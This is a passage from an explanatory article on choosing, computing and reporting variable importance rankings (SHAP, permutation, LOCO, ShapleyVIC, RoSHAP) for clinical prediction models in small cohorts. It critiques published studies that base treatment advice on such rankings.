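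Both measures need someone to supply the diagram, and Carriero and colleagues say that one is rarely available for clinical models with many predictors. Some researchers estimate the diagram from the data instead. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this with an algorithm that uses statistical tests to find which variables are related, and Bucur (2025) lists other such work in a talk. In a small cohort, statistical tests often miss weak relationships. With 300 patients, a test at the usual 5% threshold would miss a true correlation of 0.1 about 59% of the time, and the algorithm could then leave out an arrow that belongs in the diagram.

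### From a ranking to clinical advice

Some clinical papers base their advice directly on a ranking. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Establishment and validation of a clinical prediction model for perioperative pneumonia*, studied 698 older patients with a hip fracture and a previous stroke, of whom 244 developed pneumonia. SHAP ranked albumin (a blood protein), haemoglobin, age and a marker of heart strain highest. They write that this provides "clear targets for clinical intervention", and they recommend raising haemoglobin before surgery and giving patients more protein.

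The ranking does not justify this advice. Li and colleagues list swallowing ability and stroke severity among the factors they did not record. A patient who cannot swallow well may eat too little, which could lower albumin, and may also breathe in food, which can cause pneumonia. In that case, low albumin would help predict pneumonia in the same way that insulin predicted kidney disease, and raising albumin would not stop the patient from breathing in food.

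The evidence that albumin was even a strong predictor is also inconsistent. Albumin averaged 35.9 g/L in patients with pneumonia and 36.6 g/L in the others. If it followed a bell-shaped distribution in each group, with the reported spread, albumin alone would have an AUC of about 0.55, but the paper reports 0.78.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also ranked albumin first in *Incidence and independent risk factors for postoperative delirium in ICU patients*, a study of 302 heart surgery patients, 85 of whom developed delirium. Albumin had a mean absolute SHAP value of 2.81, compared with 0.95 for a score of illness severity, which ranked last of the five predictors. They conclude that their results provide "key evidence" for prevention and intervention strategies. However, in their logistic regression, the severity score had the largest coefficient of the five and almost the same Wald chi-square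 as albumin (26.2 against 26.1). Applying the linear SHAP formula to their published coefficients and patient data gives both predictors a value of about 1.1, so it is unclear why their SHAP values differ so much.

The second-ranked predictor, time on a ventilator, may also be a result of delirium rather than a cause. If some patients became delirious while still on the ventilator, the delirium may have prolonged their ventilation.

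To justify treating low albumin, researchers would first need to show that it came before the complication. They would then need an analysis designed to estimate albumin's effect, adjusted for likely causes of both low albumin and the complication, such as inflammation, poor nutrition and the severity of the illness. The strongest evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to a specific treatment. "Raising albumin" is too vague, because an albumin infusion and a better diet could raise it by the same amount but affect complications differently.

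Research on albumin gives reasons for caution. *Association Between Postoperative Day 7 Hypoalbuminemia and Mortality After Surgery* attributes the fall in albumin after an operation to inflammation, not poor nutrition, and suggests this may be why supplements have not consistently helped. *Effect of hypoalbuminemia on postoperative pulmonary complications after thoracoscopic anatomical lung resection* cites earlier work in which infusions given only to correct low albumin before surgery did little to improve outcomes, and advises treating the underlying cause in mild cases.

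*Preoperative hypoalbuminemia was associated with acute kidney injury in high-risk patients* also found an association with albumin, but called for prospective trials of infusions or nutritional therapy rather than recommending either treatment. Such trials can require many more patients than the cohorts that found the association. If 35% of patients develop pneumonia, as in the hip-fracture study, a trial would need about 1,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that reduced this to 28%.

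## How should a ranking from a small cohort be made and reported?

Researchers make most of the decisions behind a ranking before they calculate any scores. It helps to write those decisions down in advance, because anyone who tries several models and measures will be tempted to publish the chart that looks most convincing.

### Choosing the question and the measure

The question decides which measure to use:

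| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which predictors does this model rely on? | Permutation importance or marginal SHAP |
| Which test could a hospital stop collecting? | LOCO or conditional permutation |
| Which single test predicts best by itself? | Accuracy of a model with only that test |
| How much information does each predictor carry, including what it shares with others? | LMG, or SAGE with conditional averages |
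| What would change the outcome? | None of these; it needs a causal analysis |

Uncorrected impurity importance is a poor choice for all five. In *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2024) used 20 predictors to predict survival in 7,490 people in Singapore whose hearts had restarted after a cardiac arrest. A random forest's impurity scores ranked the six numeric predictors (age and five ambulance timings) highest. A heart rhythm that a defibrillator can treat ranked lower, even though it multiplied the odds of survival by 6.6 in a logistic regression.

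### Removing and grouping predictors

The next step is to remove any predictor that contains the outcome, such as body mass index in a model of obesity. A useful test is whether a doctor could know the value for a new patient at the time of the prediction. Length of follow-up fails this test in a model of death, as does total time on a ventilator in a model of delirium.

Researchers should then group predictors that measure nearly the same thing. They can do this using clinical knowledge and the correlations between predictors. Neither requires outcome data, so grouping doesn't use up any of the information in a small number of events.

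A breast cancer study shows what can happen when related predictors are not grouped. *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (Aich, Hewage and Murshed, 2025) predicted death from the disease within five years in 1,363 patients, of whom 325 died. The clinical predictors included tumour size, the number of affected lymph nodes, and the Nottingham Prognostic Index, which combines size, lymph nodes and tumour grade. The index ranked first by permutation importance, but the middle 95% of its scores ran from −0.0016 to 0.0373, so it failed the study's test of stability. Shuffling the index alone leaves size and lymph nodes in place, so the model can still get much of the same information from them. Shuffling all the related predictors together would show how much the extent of the tumour matters.

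The way to score a group depends on the measure:

- **LOCO:** leave out the whole group and refit the model.
- **Permutation importance:** give each patient another patient's values for the whole group, which keeps the combinations within the group realistic.
- **SHAP:** add up the group's signed values for each patient, then average the absolute totals over patients.

The order of those steps matters for SHAP. If two markers have values of +0.3 and −0.1 for a patient, the group's value is 0.2, but adding the absolute values would give 0.4. Grouping can also remove some of the arbitrary differences between models. In the earlier example, two trees with identical predictions ranked fever and cough in opposite orders, but the pair's total SHAP value was 48 in both.

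### Testing the model and attaching intervals

If the model cannot predict held-out patients better than chance, ranking its predictors is pointless. The test is fair only if every step that learns from the data uses the training patients alone. Aich and colleagues, for example, filled in missing values and rescaled the predictors separately within each training fold.

If the model passes, researchers can use the bootstrap to compute intervals for the scores and ranks. They should test each refitted model on patients who are not in its bootstrap sample.

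Overlapping intervals are a poor guide to whether two predictors are tied, because one can still score higher than the other in almost every refit. It is better to calculate the difference between their scores in each refit and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero. Some pairs will still appear to differ by chance. Sixteen predictors form 120 pairs, so if all of them were tied, about six pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% level.

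*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a quicker check that needs no refitting. It keeps the tree's splits fixed and calculates how much the SHAP values could change if a few more patients with unknown diagnoses joined the data. Suppose 20 of the 50 patients in one of the tree's final groups have diabetes, so the predicted risk is 40%. If two more patients joined that group, the risk could be between 20/52 (38.5%) and 22/52 (42.3%). The method finds the lowest and highest SHAP values over all the ways of placing the extra patients.

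These are the results for one patient whom a decision tree classified as not diabetic, with two patients added:

| Predictor | Size of SHAP value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

Glucose and body mass index are clearly the top two for this patient and this tree, though not necessarily for the whole cohort, and either could be first. The intervals also don't account for the different splits that a new sample might produce. Zhu and colleagues compared the widths of their intervals with how much SHAP values varied over 100 bootstrap refits. In the diabetes data, the rank correlation between the two was 0.57 for single trees and 0.83 for random forests. The method can therefore help identify fragile explanations, but a cohort ranking still needs the bootstrap.

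### A worked report

Here is a report for an invented cohort of 300 patients, of whom 90 died within a year. The question is which measurements a hospital could stop collecting, so the importance measure is LOCO. The model is a ridge logistic regression with nine predictors in six groups, and its AUC on held-out patients is 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.80).

| Group | AUC lost without it (percentage points) | 95% interval | Rank interval |
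|---|---|---|---|
| **Tied for first** | | | |
| Kidney function (creatinine, urea, filtration rate) | 4.2 | 1.9 to 6.8 | 1–3 |
| Ejection fraction | 3.7 | 1.6 to 6.0 | 1–3 |
| Age | 3.1 | 1.2 to 5.1 | 1–3 |
| **Not ranked** | | | |
| Inflammation (C-reactive protein, white cell count) | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.6 | 4–6 |
| Sodium | 0.2 | −0.6 to 1.1 | 4–6 |
| Diabetes | −0.1 | −0.8 to 0.6 | 4–6 |

The accompanying text could read:

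> Kidney function, ejection fraction and age each improved the prediction of death within a year. The data do not show which of the three matters most. Any contribution from inflammation markers, sodium or diabetes was too small to measure in this cohort. These results do not show whether treating any of these factors would prevent deaths.

"Tied" means that the data cannot show which predictor is more important, not that the predictors are equally important. If kidney function and age are tied, kidney function could still be twice as important as age, or less important. A line between two tiers is justified only if every group above it reliably scores higher than every group below it. If a predictor is tied with both the one above it and the one below it, but those two clearly differ, it is better to report only the rank intervals.

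### Averaging scores or combining models

A single flexible model may divide credit arbitrarily between correlated predictors, so researchers often fit many models. They can average the importance scores from each model, or average the models' predictions and calculate each predictor's importance in the combined model.

Caraker and colleagues take the first approach in a method called DASH, their answer to the conflict they proved between stable and complete rankings:

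1. Fit at least 25 models with different random seeds.
2. Calculate each predictor's mean absolute SHAP in every model.
3. Average the scores over the models.
4. For each pair of predictors, divide the average gap by its standard error, and report a tie if the result is below 1.96.

They also give a formula for the number of models needed to put a pair in the right order about 95% of the time:

number of models = 2.71 × σ²/Δ².

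Here Δ is the true average gap between the two scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough.

In a small cohort, the test for ties can separate two predictors simply because more models were fitted. Suppose the average gap between them is 0.002 and its standard deviation is 0.010. The test statistic is 1.0 with 25 models, which is a tie, and 2.0 with 100 models, which is not. The extra models add no patients, so the result shows which predictor tends to rank higher in this dataset, but not which would rank higher in another sample. A team with a small cohort should therefore fit each model to a different bootstrap sample and judge ties by how much the gap varies across models.

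Paillard and colleagues studied which approach gives scores closer to the true importance in the population. They divide a fitted model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible model, into three parts:

- **Approximation error** arises when the chosen type of model cannot represent the true relationship. For example, a straight line cannot represent a risk that is high at both low and high blood pressure.
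- **Estimation error** arises because the model learned from a limited number of patients.
- **Optimisation error** arises from random choices during fitting, such as a neural network's starting weights.

Combining models fitted to different bootstrap samples reduces estimation error, and combining models with different seeds reduces optimisation error. Neither reduces approximation error.

LOCO is sensitive to excess error in both of the models it compares. Averaging ten LOCO scores leaves the average effect of that error unchanged, while averaging the predictions first lets some of it cancel. For squared-error loss, Paillard and colleagues show that this multiplies the part of the LOCO error caused by the models by

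ρ + (1 − ρ)/B,

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so nearly half of that error disappears. Error from having few test patients remains.

Their simulations agreed with the theory. With 512 observations and 20 predictors, the combined neural network gave more accurate LOCO scores than averaging did in all three test problems. They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. The combined model explained 62% of the variation, while its ten members explained 54% on average. It gave clearer scores to two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat, whereas the error bars for the averaged scores largely overlapped zero.

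Combining models also improved SAGE scores. It made little difference to conditional permutation because that method uses the same model before and after the shuffle, so most of the excess error cancels out.

The two results are compatible because DASH is designed to keep the order the same when someone refits the model, while Paillard and colleagues aim for scores close to the true ones. Paillard and colleagues also did not analyse mean absolute SHAP, the measure DASH uses.

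The choice affects SHAP importance because values with opposite signs can cancel when models are combined. If the combined model averages predictions on the scale that SHAP explains, its marginal SHAP value for each patient is the average of the separate models' values. The sign is dropped only after this averaging, whereas DASH drops the signs before averaging over models. Suppose two models give a predictor values of +0.3 and −0.1 for the same patient. The combined model gives 0.1, but DASH counts the average size, 0.2.

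A noise predictor that raises the predicted risk in some refits and lowers it in others will therefore keep a sizeable DASH score but shrink towards zero in the combined model. The two approaches agree for near-duplicates that always change the prediction in the same direction, since values of +0.5 and +0.1 average 0.3 either way. So the combined model is the better choice when noise is the main concern, as it often is in a small cohort. A hospital checking a calculator it already uses should score that calculator alone.

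All the models are fitted to data from the same patients, whichever approach researchers choose. To get intervals, they need to repeat the whole procedure, including the combining step, in each bootstrap sample.

### ShapleyVIC and RoSHAP

ShapleyVIC measures importance across many regression models that fit almost equally well. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, describe the method:

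1. Fit a logistic regression.
2. Generate other sets of coefficients around the fitted ones, and keep a few hundred whose loss is within 5% of the best.
3. Calculate every predictor's SAGE value in each model.
4. Pool the values with a random-effects meta-analysis, as if each model were a separate study.

The result is an average score with a 95% prediction interval, which shows the range of scores to expect from another near-optimal model. A predictor counts as important if its whole interval is above zero.

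In the cardiac arrest study, the researchers found 13 of the 20 predictors important with ShapleyVIC and 10 significant with ordinary logistic regression, using all 4,494 training patients. They then repeated both analyses in smaller random samples. With 2,500 patients, the ShapleyVIC results were similar, apart from some changes of order in the top ten and of significance among the weaker predictors. In the logistic regression, two predictors that had ranked seventh and ninth by p-value were no longer significant.

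With 500 patients, only four predictors were significant in the logistic regression. In three further samples of 500, it consistently identified only two, the initial heart rhythm and the use of an advanced airway. ShapleyVIC still identified most of the predictors from the full analysis, but it also ranked sex and the use of a public defibrillator as important, which the full analysis had not. The researchers report that false positives became more likely in smaller samples, and that results were still reasonable with 250 patients but unstable with 150.

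The false positives may arise because the interval describes variation among models, not among samples of patients. The 5% tolerance stays the same in a smaller cohort, although the coefficients become much less certain. ShapleyVIC's rule for correlated predictors is also questionable, because it uses the absolute value of the SAGE score whenever a predictor's variance inflation factor is above 2. This treats large negative scores as side effects of correlation, but a predictor that actually makes predictions worse would also look important.

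RoSHAP, from Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, builds stability into the score itself. They refit the model to many bootstrap samples and add up the absolute SHAP values for each predictor among the patients left out of each sample. The score is

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m²/s,

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the predictor's total is zero, m is the median of the other totals and s is the standard deviation of all the totals.

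They illustrate the need for this with gene data from 72 leukaemia patients. Three models trained on different splits of the patients all classified the test patients correctly, but their top three genes differed. In a simulation with 600 observations and 1,000 predictors, ten of which were truly related to the outcome, RoSHAP placed eight of those ten in its top 12. A single SHAP analysis gave the strongest of the ten a score of zero.

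However, RoSHAP can penalise useful predictors that are correlated. Suppose two near-duplicates share a total importance of 10, and each refit assigns all of it to one of them at random. Each has P₀ = 0.5, m = 10 and s = 5, so each scores 0.5 × 100/5 = 10. An unrelated predictor with a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 25, although the pair's total importance is twice that median. Scoring the pair as a group avoids this penalty.

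### Merging rankings from different measures

Some researchers merge the rankings from several measures into one. A common method is the Borda count, which gives a predictor one point for each predictor ranked below it, then adds up its points across the rankings. With three predictors, first place gets 2 points, second gets 1 and third gets 0.

The merged order depends on which measures go in. The earlier example with a perfectly known model had two correlated predictors, X₁ and X₂, and an independent one, X₃:

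| Measures merged | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, LOCO, conditional permutation | 4 | 0 | 5 | X₃, X₁, X₂ |
| Permutation, variance explained alone, LMG | 6 | 2 | 1 | X₁, X₂, X₃ |

X₃ comes first in one merged ranking and last in the other, although the model and the patients are the same. The first set mostly measures what each predictor adds to the others, and the second mostly measures all the information it carries. A merged ranking hides this difference and doesn't clearly measure either quantity. If measures disagree, showing their rankings side by side, each labelled with what it measures, is more informative.

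Merging rankings makes more sense when they all use the same measure and differ only in the model or the sample. For example, *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores* pools ShapleyVIC results from many regression models into one ranking and uses it to choose 6 of 41 candidate predictors of early death or unplanned readmission. The resulting risk score performed about as well as a 16-predictor model based on a machine-learning ranking. This supports using the pooled ranking to choose a short list, but it doesn't show that the six predictors are in the right order, since other short lists might predict equally well.

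### When to leave the ranking out

It is best not to publish a ranking if the model may be no better than chance on held-out patients, or if most of the rank intervals cover nearly the whole list. Setting a rule in advance makes that decision easier to accept. Aich and colleagues called a predictor stable only if at least 80% of its 25 permutation scores were positive and their 2.5th percentile was above zero. Age was the only clinical predictor that passed, although it ranked third. None of the 489 genes passed, so the team treated the gene results as exploratory.

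The 25 scores used in their rule came from only five models, trained on overlapping sets of patients, so the range of scores is not a confidence interval. A predictor that fails the test may still be useful, as the Nottingham Prognostic Index illustrates.

Piraianu, Culea-Florescu and colleagues (2026) chose not to use SHAP in *Machine Learning Identifies High-Risk Suicide Profiles in a Population-Based Forensic Registry*. They analysed 395 suicides in two Romanian counties to see which of 11 predictors distinguished the most common method from all others. Only 23 deaths involved other methods, or about two per predictor. They argued that SHAP values based on so few cases "would communicate a precision the data do not support". They added that SHAP's main advantages would not apply because nine of the predictors were yes/no.

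The concern is reasonable, but it also applies to other measures. Piraianu and colleagues still ranked the predictors by permutation importance, regression coefficients and rank correlation, all of which depended on the same 23 deaths. All three methods ranked previous suicide attempts first and a suicide note second. But the two odds ratios were almost the same, at 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.72) and 0.55 (0.34 to 0.76), so calling the predictors tied would be safer. In the cardiac arrest study, a sample of 150 patients would contain about 23 survivors, and ShapleyVIC was unstable at that size.

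If there are too few events for a ranking, researchers can still report the coefficients of a simple model with confidence intervals, having chosen both the model and the order of its predictors in advance.

The registry study followed TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting prediction models. The checklist covers much of what a reader needs to judge the model behind a ranking, such as sample size, missing data, model building and performance. But following it does not ensure that the importance scores are reliable or come with intervals. Piraianu and colleagues give intervals for their odds ratios but report each permutation score as a single number.

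A study that publishes a ranking should report the exact measure, the software version and settings, and which patients the scores come from. For SHAP, readers need to know whether the values are on the log-odds or probability scale and which background patients the software used. If the study reports intervals, it should state whether the patients, the random seed or both changed between refits.
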